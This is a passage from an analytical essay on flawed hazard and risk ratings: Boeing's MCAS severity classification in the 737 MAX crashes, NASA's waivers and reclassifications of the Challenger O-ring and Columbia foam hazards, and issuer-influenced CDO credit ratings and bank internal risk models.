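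The simulator test also left out the cause of the failure, so it did not test whether pilots could work out what was happening. Boeing made the stabilizer move and tested whether pilots could handle it, but did not simulate the alarms that a bad sensor would also set off. In the crashes, one pilot's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the displays warned that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings differed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alarms would affect pilots' responses.

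### Three seconds to react

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the figure in federal guidance as four seconds. The two figures are compatible, because guidance that KNKT describes allows at least one second to notice a failure and at least three more before starting to recover.

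That guidance, though, sets these delays as minimums for assessing a recovery. A test pilot who knows what is coming must wait at least that long before reacting, but the delays are not evidence that an ordinary crew will react that quickly.

Boeing had some evidence that a pilot might be slower. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in the simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". This was a serious warning, even though one slow response does not establish what is typical, because test pilots usually have more skill and know more about the design than airline pilots. According to KNKT, Boeing also considered the case in which MCAS kept going until the pilot responded, and gave it the same class as a three-second movement. The class therefore depended heavily on how quickly Boeing thought the pilot would respond.

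The Lion Air captain first reacted by pulling back on the column in under two seconds, faster than Boeing had assumed. But he did not use electric trim until MCAS had moved the stabilizer for ten seconds, and on the second activation he took eight seconds to use it. The day before, another crew flying the same aircraft with the same bad sensor had reacted in two to three seconds. Even with a third pilot in the cockpit to help, they needed 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to work out that they should switch off the electric trim.

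Boeing's more serious mistake was to assume that, after their first reaction, pilots would fully undo each nose-down movement by MCAS. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. After the captain handed over control, the first officer trimmed too little each time, so the movements accumulated. By the end, the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75, and could not hold the nose up.

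KNKT also found faults outside Boeing. A repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor, the previous crew had not reported everything that happened, and the first officer had a record of difficulty handling aircraft. A severity rating has to allow for such problems, because some failures will happen on poorly maintained aircraft with struggling crews.

### More authority under the old rating

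In March 2016, after flight tests showed that the MAX needed more help near a stall at low speed, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. At high speed, the limit stayed at about 0.65 degrees.

Boeing kept the Major rating. It reasoned that a given movement is more dangerous at high speed, where little had changed, so the worst case had not changed. KNKT's account of the checks is inconsistent. According to one passage, Boeing tested the maximum low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it Minor, but according to another, it never simulated a movement of 2.5 degrees. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in the simulator and left the rating unchanged.

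Even if Boeing did simulate the larger movement, its reasoning was sound only for a single activation. The stabilizer could move at most 4.2 degrees nose-down. MCAS would have needed seven uncorrected activations to move it that far under the old limit, but needed only two under the new one. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but decided they were no worse than one because the pilots would trim back each time.

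The change also made Boeing's assumption about reaction time more important. KNKT gives the normal movement as 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees a second. At that rate, the original activation would end after about two seconds, before a pilot who took three seconds to react could stop it. The new one would take about nine seconds, which fits the nine- and ten-second movements recorded in the crashes. A pilot who was too slow to interrupt it would now face a movement about three times as large as a pilot who stopped it after three seconds.

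The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not analyse single or multiple failures of MCAS after the redesign. Boeing also failed to update its safety assessment of the stabilizer system, which left the original rating out of date. It told the FAA's flight-test staff about the new limit and sent the agency an updated description of the system, but the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known. These specialists were best placed to notice the outdated rating, and they were relying on an old document.

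### What a Catastrophic rating would have required

A Catastrophic rating would have made the maximum permitted failure rate 10,000 times lower. Boeing would then have had to show that its design met that limit, using two analyses that the Major class did not require.

A failure modes and effects analysis starts with each part and traces what happens if it fails. For the sensor, it would have shown that a false high reading makes MCAS push the nose down, even if nothing else goes wrong. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If an accident requires two independent failures, engineers multiply their probabilities. Here one bad sensor was enough to start the sequence, so an unintended activation was at least as likely as a bad sensor.

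Boeing would next have compared the sensor's failure rate with the limit. It counted 25 false stall warnings on 737s, mostly caused by these sensors, over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per 10 million hours. MCAS used only one of the two sensors on a given flight, so roughly half of those failures would have affected it, or about one per 19 million hours.

KNKT estimates a much higher rate, one failure per million sensor-hours, based on a single failure in the MAX's first 500,000 flight hours, with two sensors on each aircraft. Because the estimate relies on one event, it is very imprecise, with a 95% range from about one failure per 40 million sensor-hours to one per 180,000. The second crash, less than five months later, makes the higher rate more plausible, but Boeing could not have known that when it certified the MAX.

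| Class | Limit | At one failure per 19 million hours | At one failure per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | Passes | Passes |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | Passes narrowly | Fails by a factor of 10 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | Fails by a factor of about 50 | Fails by a factor of 1,000 |

A single sensor easily met the limit for a Major failure but could not have met the one for a Catastrophic failure. Using only one sensor, even an excellent one, would also have broken the second rule, against single failures. Under a Catastrophic rating, Boeing would have had to redesign the system. The simplest change would have been for MCAS to compare the aircraft's two existing sensors and switch off if they disagreed. Alternatively, Boeing could have limited MCAS so that pilots could always overcome a false activation.

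A higher severity rating would also have brought in the FAA, whose rules required its staff to be directly involved in safety-critical decisions. The agency's acting head later accepted that MCAS should have been classed as safety-critical. Because Boeing never gave MCAS the top rating, it never had to ask for the kind of waiver that NASA sought for known hazards on the Shuttle.

KNKT argues for a Hazardous rating. This is defensible on a strict reading, since Catastrophic means that the aircraft cannot continue safely, and one of the three crews who faced the failure landed. But a rating that depends on the crew working out what to do in time is a weak basis for a design, especially when Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. Under a Hazardous rating, Boeing would still have had to do both analyses and would have seen how much depended on one sensor. It might then have used the long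 record of few failures to argue for keeping the design.

### The price of simulator training

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 it agreed with Southwest Airlines, its first US customer for the MAX, to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest used all its options.

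The MAX's chief project engineer told committee staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 Boeing managers rejected a computer-based check on the airspeed sensors, partly because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. That June, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to their minutes, "there may be a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was new.

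The Southwest contract gave Boeing a reason to prefer a lower class, and AI ratings can go wrong in the same way. But the contract does not fully explain why MCAS relied on a single sensor. Using both sensors would not obviously have required simulator training, because the pilots would have had nothing new to do. The contract better explains why Boeing avoided drawing attention to MCAS. A higher rating would have raised the question of what pilots should do when MCAS failed, and more training was one possible answer.

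Boeing was also competing with Airbus's new A320neo and trying to hold down costs and stay on schedule. In a conference room, managers kept a countdown clock, which the head of the MAX programme called an "excitement generator". The committee clearly shows this pressure, but the pressure does not establish that anyone chose the Major class to save money.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA relied on Boeing for much of the work of certifying the MAX. In 2009 it had authorised the company to do certification work on its behalf, including determining whether new designs met safety standards. Boeing could choose employees for this role, and they represented the FAA though Boeing still paid them.

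The rules and audits that KNKT cites show how common this was. According to an FAA order, heavy workloads limited the agency's staff to "a small fraction of the whole". A 2011 government audit found that people outside the FAA had made about 90% of the compliance decisions for a new design at one manufacturer. The audit predates Boeing's application to certify the MAX, so the 90% figure does not cover that aircraft.

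Some of these employees noticed the danger. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA is angle of attack). In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot in a test flight, one raised concerns about bad sensor readings, but colleagues discounted those concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is close to what happened on the Lion Air flight.

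The House committee found that the employees acting for the FAA did not pass these concerns on to the agency. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's managers were poorly informed too. The chief project engineer approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

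Regulators from several countries reached similar conclusions in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's certification proposals properly (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the FAA had assigned too few specialists. The regulators also blamed Boeing for not briefing the agency adequately (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019).

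### Error and concealment

Honest error can explain much of the severity rating. Boeing's assumptions followed official guidance, and the company had used them for other aircraft. Its engineers considered repeated activations but misjudged them. Nothing in the investigators' accounts shows that Boeing believed the failure should be classed as Catastrophic but recorded it as Major.

Boeing's withholding of the test pilot's ten-second response is harder to excuse. Boeing recorded the response in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about it. The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared this important information with the FAA, airlines or pilots, although it was not required to.

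The evidence of concealment is stronger for an alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing learned in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. It kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines, and a manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked. Boeing had again underestimated the severity of a fault, concluding that this one was not a safety issue. KNKT thought a working alert would probably have led the previous crew to report the disagreement and engineers to find the bad sensor.

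Pilots did not know about MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Boeing asked the FAA to agree to this omission in March 2016, hours after its managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, the only person charged, in 2022. Boeing's admission concerned training, and the Major rating was already more than three years old when MCAS was redesigned. The deception therefore does not show that the original rating was dishonest, though it helped keep pilots from learning about a system whose failure the rating had treated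 as manageable.

### The reforms

The FAA required changes to the MAX before letting it fly again in November 2020. FAA (2021) lists the software's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The new software compares both sensors, activates only once for each steep-angle event, and lets pilots overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

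The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts that reviewed the redesign. The team's members came from NASA, the US Air Force and other organizations, and from parts of the FAA that had not certified the original MAX.

The NTSB wanted wider changes because the same assumptions might have affected other aircraft. It made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers reconsider how multiple alarms affect pilots and that the FAA develop better ways to validate assumptions about how pilots respond. The international regulators made 12 recommendations of their own, with more emphasis on how pilots handle automation, as PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports.

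Congress acted on several of these findings in December 2020, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must validate assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates approval of critical design features. It also approves the employees a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees' work can face penalties. In 2024 the FAA added the ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe to its general rule for aircraft systems, having previously relied partly on guidance.

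These reforms address the causes of the MCAS rating quite directly, but no one yet knows how many wrong ratings they have prevented. Fatal crashes caused by design errors are so rare that several years without one are little evidence that the reforms work. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off a MAX in flight because bolts were missing. That was a manufacturing failure, so it provides little evidence about whether severity ratings have improved, though it cast doubt on Boeing's wider safety practices.

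An expert panel created by the 2020 law gave some more direct evidence the following month. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of employees acting for the FAA, which reduced opportunities to interfere with their work or retaliate against them. But Boeing could still retaliate through decisions about their pay and temporary layoffs.

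## How NASA waived and reclassified known Shuttle hazards

In December 1982 NASA gave its most severe rating to the rocket joint that failed three years later, destroying the Space Shuttle Challenger and killing seven astronauts. Unlike Boeing, which rated a failure of MCAS too low, NASA rated the joint correctly, but it then signed a waiver and kept flying. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged a second Shuttle, Columbia, and another seven astronauts died. NASA had at first treated falling foam as a danger to the crew, but over two decades it came to treat the foam mainly as a repair problem.

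### Criticality categories and waivers

NASA rated each Shuttle component by what would happen if it failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) lists the categories. Failure of a Criticality 1 component would destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. Failure of a Criticality 2 component would end the mission, and everything else was Criticality 3. An "R" meant the component had a backup, so a 1R failure would be fatal only if the backup failed too. Engineers had to assume the worst conditions when they chose a category, and the definitions don't include how likely a failure is.

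NASA also required most Shuttle systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end safely after one failure. A Criticality 1 component could not meet this rule, so before it could fly, a manager had to sign a waiver supported by a written argument for keeping the design. Some exceptions were unavoidable because a spacecraft cannot carry a spare of everything. But the waivers meant that a Criticality 1 rating, the highest, did not by itself stop a launch.

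### The booster joint

Each of the Shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between the cases against the burning gas. In a 1977 test, pressure made the joint open slightly, although its designers had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, warned in 1978 of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". Thiokol, the manufacturer, disputed how far the joint opened, and the two sides still disagreed when Challenger made its final flight.

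| Date | What NASA decided | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 1980 | Rated the joint 1R | The backup might not seal once pressure passed 40% of the maximum |
| March 1982 | Cleared the third flight without discussing the rings | Gas had eroded a primary ring on the second flight |
| 17 December 1982 | Changed the rating to Criticality 1 | New tests showed that the backup could not be relied on |
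| 28 March 1983 | Signed the waiver | The next launch was a week away |
| 30 March 1984 | Cleared a flight, accepting some erosion | Erosion had returned in February |
| 21 February 1985 | Called the risk acceptable, citing the backup | On the coldest flight so far, gas had got past two primary rings in these joints |
| July 1985 | Imposed a launch constraint on a related joint, then waived it for six flights | A primary ring there had never sealed, and its backup had eroded |
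| 19 August 1985 | Heard a briefing that it was safe to keep flying | The same briefing called the lack of a good backup "most critical" |
| 23 January 1986 | Recorded the problem as closed | Nobody had fixed it |
| 28 January 1986 | Launched Challenger | The joint was at 31°F, and the previous coldest launch was at 53°F |

The 1980 rating was too low by NASA's own rules, since engineers had to assume the worst and did not know whether the backup would work. Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme manager, told investigators that he would have read the accompanying text as describing a Criticality 1 joint.

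The 1982 correction changed little because many managers did not believe it. Glynn Lunney, who approved the waiver at programme level, still expected the backup to work unless the parts had an unlucky combination of dimensions. Problem reports kept listing the joint as 1R, and one tracking system still did so five weeks after the accident. In February 1985 NASA's top-level review accepted the damage partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had rated the joint Criticality 1 because it could not count on the backup.

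NASA also kept increasing the amount of damage it would tolerate. In 1984 managers accepted O-ring erosion because a calculation put the maximum at 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint, lower on the booster, lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum.

Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, responded with a launch constraint, NASA's term for a problem serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it before each flight. The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, which NASA rated 1R, but not to the joints between the cases, which had a higher rating and a less reliable backup. Mulloy said that a weak leak test had missed a bad ring in the nozzle, and that the other joints already had a stronger test. But the stronger test sometimes blew holes in the putty protecting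 the rings. The joints between the cases were damaged once in the first nine flights, and on more than half of the later ones.

That December, Marshall asked for problems that had been open for six months or more to be closed. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote the request to close the O-ring problem while his company was still looking for a fix. Asked why, he told the Rogers Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said staff then recorded the closure by mistake. Challenger therefore flew five days later with no record of the constraint or of a waiver.

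Thiokol had reported in February 1985 that cold made leaks more likely. The night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, because they left out the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had ring damage, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

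### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. He observed that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

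Over 300 flights, the engineers' estimate implies an average of three losses and a 95% chance of at least one, while the managers' estimate implies an average of 0.003 losses and a 0.3% chance of at least one. NASA lost two Shuttles in the first 113 flights. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights is about 31% under the engineers' estimate and less than one in a million under the managers'.

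The managers had little evidence for their figure. NASA officials argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman thought this might mean only that it ought to be close to 1. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000.

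Engineers also disagreed with each other. For the Shuttle's main engines, Marshall's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300 and the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, while NASA's managers again claimed 1 in 100,000.

Feynman also objected to how officials used "safety factor". Gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and tests had shown that a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The designer had not meant the beam to crack at all, so the crack shows that the design has failed, and nobody can assume the next crack will be as shallow.

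### The foam

The Shuttle's external fuel tank was coated in foam to keep ice from forming on it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's original specification prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew. NASA had required the heat shield to withstand only impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a US penny dropped from one foot. Debris hit the Shuttle on its first flight in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time approving the launch if they had known about the debris beforehand.

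The largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where struts joined the tank to the Shuttle. NASA at first recorded these losses as In-Flight Anomalies, which staff had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch.

| Flight and launch date | What came off | How NASA classified it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, 18 June 1983 | First known piece of the ramp, 19 by 12 inches | Anomaly, closed after NASA repaired the heat shield |
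| STS-32R, 9 January 1990 | Part of the ramp | Anomaly, closed after a theory about gas trapped in the foam |
| STS-35, 2 December 1990 | Foam from elsewhere on the tank | Anomaly, closed as "not a safety-of-flight concern" |
| STS-50, 25 June 1992 | Piece of the ramp, 26 by 10 inches | Anomaly. One office called it an accepted risk, another not a safety issue |
| STS-56, 8 April 1993 | Foam from elsewhere on the tank | Anomaly, closed as "in-family", or within past experience |
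| STS-87, 19 November 1997 | Many small pieces | Anomaly, closed as an accepted risk after ten more flights |
| STS-112, 7 October 2002 | Piece of the ramp, 4 by 5 by 12 inches | No anomaly, only an "action" to find the cause |
| STS-107, 16 January 2003 | Piece of the ramp that hit Columbia's wing | Anomaly, but only after the loss of Columbia |

Two more ramp losses, in October 1992 and March 1994, went unnoticed until the board had NASA re-examine old images.

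In the last column, an "accepted risk" is a threat that NASA understood, could not completely eliminate and thought unlikely to recur, while "not a safety-of-flight issue" means a problem that NASA understood and believed to be harmless. The foam fitted neither definition, because it kept coming off and engineers did not properly understand why. The two offices that assessed STS-50 also contradicted each other, since one accepted a danger that the other said did not exist.

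On 31 October 2002, three weeks after STS-112, managers met to decide whether the next Shuttle, STS-113, could fly. The tank's managers argued that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue. The group insisted on calling it an accepted risk, which acknowledged the danger but cleared the launch without any change to the tank. NASA's safety office had estimated a 99% chance that the same area would lose no foam. Its estimate used only 61 flights and counted the right ramp as just as likely to shed foam as the left, although nobody had ever seen the right ramp do so. One loss from 122 ramps would be 0.8%, which gives the 99% figure. But NASA already knew of four losses from the left ramp in 71 flights with usable images, or nearly 6%. The board's final count, including Columbia, was seven in 72, or about 10%.

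NASA first set the deadline for explaining the STS-112 foam loss after the launch of STS-113, then moved it past Columbia's planned return.

The day after Columbia's launch, analysts saw on film that foam had hit the left wing. Managers judged it was not a safety problem before anyone had analysed the damage. Boeing's engineers then used a computer model that predicted a hole deeper than the heat-shield tiles. They discounted this because the model usually exaggerated damage, but the board estimated that this piece of foam was 400 times larger than the debris they had checked the model against. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to request them. Anyone who argued that the foam was dangerous would have contradicted a formal review that many of those managers had attended less than three months earlier. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February.

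### What safe flights can prove

NASA completed 24 flights without losing a Shuttle before the Challenger accident, but this was weak evidence about whether the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, or 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% (0.99^24) at the higher risk and 99.98% at the lower. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should therefore still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance of being right.

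Whether losing part of a foam ramp could destroy a Shuttle is a question about severity, so the evidence comes only from flights where that happened, not from all 112 flights before Columbia. There had been six known cases, all harmless. At 95% confidence, six harmless cases rule out only a fatality rate above 39% per ramp loss (since 0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). If one flight in ten lost part of the ramp, this record was compatible with foam destroying a Shuttle as often as once every 25 flights. In October 2002 NASA knew of only four of the six cases, which were compatible with a fatality rate of up to 53%.

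The booster joint's record was even less informative about severity. The joint's Criticality 1 rating described the effect of a complete seal failure, and no joint between the cases had failed completely on the first 24 flights. Those flights could show that such a failure was uncommon in the conditions NASA had tried, but not that the crew would survive one.

A safe flight can be evidence of danger if it included a near miss. In December 1988, debris from a booster knocked a tile off the Shuttle Atlantis. By luck, the exposed spot lay over a thick aluminium plate, and the mission commander later said the heat might otherwise have burned through. The flight should have made NASA more worried about debris, even though Atlantis landed safely.

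### Habit or schedule pressure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of the O-ring decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers had largely followed the safety rules, although many people assumed they had knowingly broken them under pressure. When a ring came back damaged, engineers treated this as a warning, analysed it and found reasons to consider the risk acceptable. The next Shuttle returned safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis, so the same damage became normal and slightly worse damage became easier to accept. Because each step was small, no one had to decide to take a large risk. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance".

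Other accounts put more blame on managers and the schedule. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Rogers Commission's view that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The commission also described "unrelenting pressure" from an accelerating flight schedule. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 by 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied any undue pressure, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board believed the workers who said there was.

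If schedule pressure was the main cause, NASA should have relaxed its ratings mostly near deadlines, and managers should have privately doubted the reasons they gave. If Vaughan is right, NASA should also have relaxed its ratings when no deadline was near, and managers should have believed those reasons.

For the O-rings, the evidence mostly favours Vaughan. Several managers told investigators that they had trusted the backup, and they had presented the erosion openly at reviews. The timing of the 1983 waiver is more suspicious, because two officials in the programme said that NASA approved it so that the next Shuttle could fly. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied this. Marshall also broke NASA's rules by never telling higher levels of management about the 1985 launch constraint, and the 1983 waiver did not go through the usual control board, though the board's representatives signed it.

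Each explanation fits a different period of the foam history. NASA was calling foam a maintenance issue by 1990 and an accepted risk by 1992, long before it set the Node 2 date in 2001, so that deadline cannot explain the early changes. But it may help explain why the ramp loss on STS-112 was the first known one that NASA did not record as an anomaly. Delaying the next flight would have kept a space station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit and put the Node 2 date at risk.

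There is also some evidence of private doubt. Linda Ham, who led the management team during Columbia's flight, had attended the October review without questioning the case for flying. Five days after the launch, she wrote to her boss that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". She may have changed her mind on rereading the slides, so her message is only limited evidence that she had doubts in October.

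The two explanations are compatible. A deadline gives people a reason to want a lower rating, and a record of safe flights gives them an argument for it that they can sincerely believe. Feynman described much the same process when he wrote that engineers could not keep up with the launch schedule under the original standards, so officials altered the standards "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) uses Vaughan's phrase for both accidents and also blames constraints that the White House and Congress placed on NASA.

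A comparison within NASA suggests that schedule pressure alone did not lower safety standards. The programmers of the Shuttle's flight computers worked for the same agency and on the same launch schedule, yet Feynman found no sign that they had lowered their standards. A separate group tested their software as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious, even though it had harmed nobody. At Marshall, by contrast, the head of safety and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the software tests too, arguing that they were expensive and no longer necessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

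## Credit ratings and bank risk models in which a safer rating saves money

Investigators of the Shuttle and 737 MAX disasters had only a few ratings to examine, so they looked for motives in memos, minutes and interviews. Finance has thousands of ratings, and sometimes several banks have rated the same loan, so researchers can test whether raters give safer ratings when they have more to gain from them.

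They have done this for two systems. In the first, companies that issued securities paid agencies to rate those securities, and the rating determined who could buy them and how much capital the buyer needed. In the second, large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and trades, and those estimates determine how much capital the banks need. Capital means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks generally find it more expensive than borrowing, so a rating or estimate that lets them hold less capital saves them money.

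A self-serving rating can look just like an honest mistake. Even if every error makes the risk look too low, the cause may be a wrong assumption that a whole industry sincerely shares, such as that house prices won't fall everywhere at once. The errors are more suspicious if they grow with the rater's gain, or if the rater's other behaviour, such as the interest it charges, suggests that it knew the risk was higher.

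### Ratings paid for by the issuer

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) describes a conflict of interest in credit ratings. Issuers pay for the ratings and want favourable ones, which lower their cost of borrowing, while the investors who use them for free want accurate ones. Many pension and money market funds can hold only investment-grade securities (those rated BBB or better), and the capital insurers need depends on the ratings of the securities they hold. Under a similar rule for US banks from 2001, a bank with a $100 million slice of a mortgage security needed $1.6 million of capital if the slice had the top rating, AAA, and $8 million if it was rated BBB.

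A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) buys a pool of loans or bonds, often mortgage securities, and raises the money by selling slices of the pool, called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first and the AAA tranche last, so even a pool of mediocre assets can support a large AAA tranche, and the rating agency has to decide how large it can be.

For *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) obtained one major agency's data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, including the results of the agency's own model. The model estimated how much of a CDO's asset pool might be lost in a very bad scenario. Fitch, for instance, allowed a seven-year AAA tranche at most a 0.08% chance of default. If the pool had no more than that chance of losing over 30% of its value, up to 70% of the CDO could be rated AAA.

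Of the agency's adjustments to its model's results, 84% made the AAA tranche larger, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. The agency added the most to deals for which the model supported the smallest AAA tranches. In the bottom fifth of deals, the model supported an AAA tranche of 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 points to reach 69.4%. In the top fifth, it added essentially nothing to the model's 85.3%.

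An agency can have good reasons to depart from its model. This model left out such things as the manager's experience, outside insurance and emergency credit lines, but Griffin and Tang found that these did not explain the adjustments. They also found that the deals the agency adjusted most suffered worse downgrades than the others. If the agency had been recognising real strengths that its model missed, those deals should have held up at least as well.

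This looks like an agency working towards the tranche size that issuers expected. But the study can't show what the analysts believed, and they may have thought that their model was too harsh on some deals. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that when the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined more than two million emails, the evidence of mishandling was mostly a few embarrassing messages.

The agency also departed from its own limit on the default probability of a AAA tranche. Until March 2007, only 1.4% of AAA CDOs met the AAA standard, and more than 90% met only the standard for AA, the next rating down. Around 1 April, most new deals began to comply exactly, while follow-up reports on older deals kept to the looser standard. A wrong setting in the agency's software could have produced the same pattern, but the agency evidently knew how to apply the right standard by then and still did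 not apply it to deals it had already rated.

Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches should have been rated BBB on average, which would have reduced the value of the 916 deals by about $86 billion. A US bank would have needed five times as much capital to hold the tranches at BBB. But if the agency had kept to its model, arrangers would probably have sold smaller AAA tranches instead of accepting BBB for the same ones. By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings remained.

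Issuers could also switch agencies. They could use the agencies' software for free, so they often knew the likely rating before they applied, and for a small fee they could drop an agency that would not give the rating they wanted. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares two accounts of what followed. Under "shopping", each agency rates honestly and the issuer picks the most favourable rating, while under "catering", agencies loosen their ratings to keep the customer. The evidence favours catering, because agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor had more lenient assumptions. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P also defaulted more often than those rated by only one, which suggests that the agencies were not just learning honestly from each other's views. This is the best evidence that CDO ratings were self-serving, because it connects the adjustments to the pressure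 to win business.

### More competition as a remedy

Many policymakers thought more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this on ordinary corporate bonds, using the growth of Fitch, a third agency competing with Moody's and S&P. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. This let them compare how Moody's and S&P behaved where they faced more or less competition.

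As Fitch grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P moved closer to AAA and became less closely related to bond yields and less able to predict default. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade where Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large one.

Becker and Milbourn considered whether Fitch had simply grown in industries that were harder to rate. Accounting ratios predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, which suggests that those industries were not harder to rate. Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's later growth from its market share in 1995, which predated the events they were studying, and used the prediction in place of its actual share. The causal claim is still open to dispute. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined it in *Does Increased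 Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlling for the possibility that Fitch's market share was not an independent cause.

If competition did cause the decline, the agencies may have inflated ratings to please issuers, or they may have put less effort into accuracy because a good reputation would earn them less in future. Less effort alone would make ratings less accurate but not higher, so the rise in ratings suggests that the agencies were trying to please issuers. Either way, competition for issuers' business was a poor remedy while issuers still chose and paid the agencies.

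### How a lower default estimate cuts a bank's capital

Banks that use their own models don't need to persuade a rating agency. Plosser and Santos summarise how this came about in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*. The first Basel accord, an international agreement on bank capital, put loans into broad categories with fixed risk weights. A bank multiplied each loan by its weight and held capital against the total. Under the second accord, a bank could calculate a loan's weight from its own estimates of the probability of default, the amount the borrower would owe at default, and the share of that amount the bank would lose.

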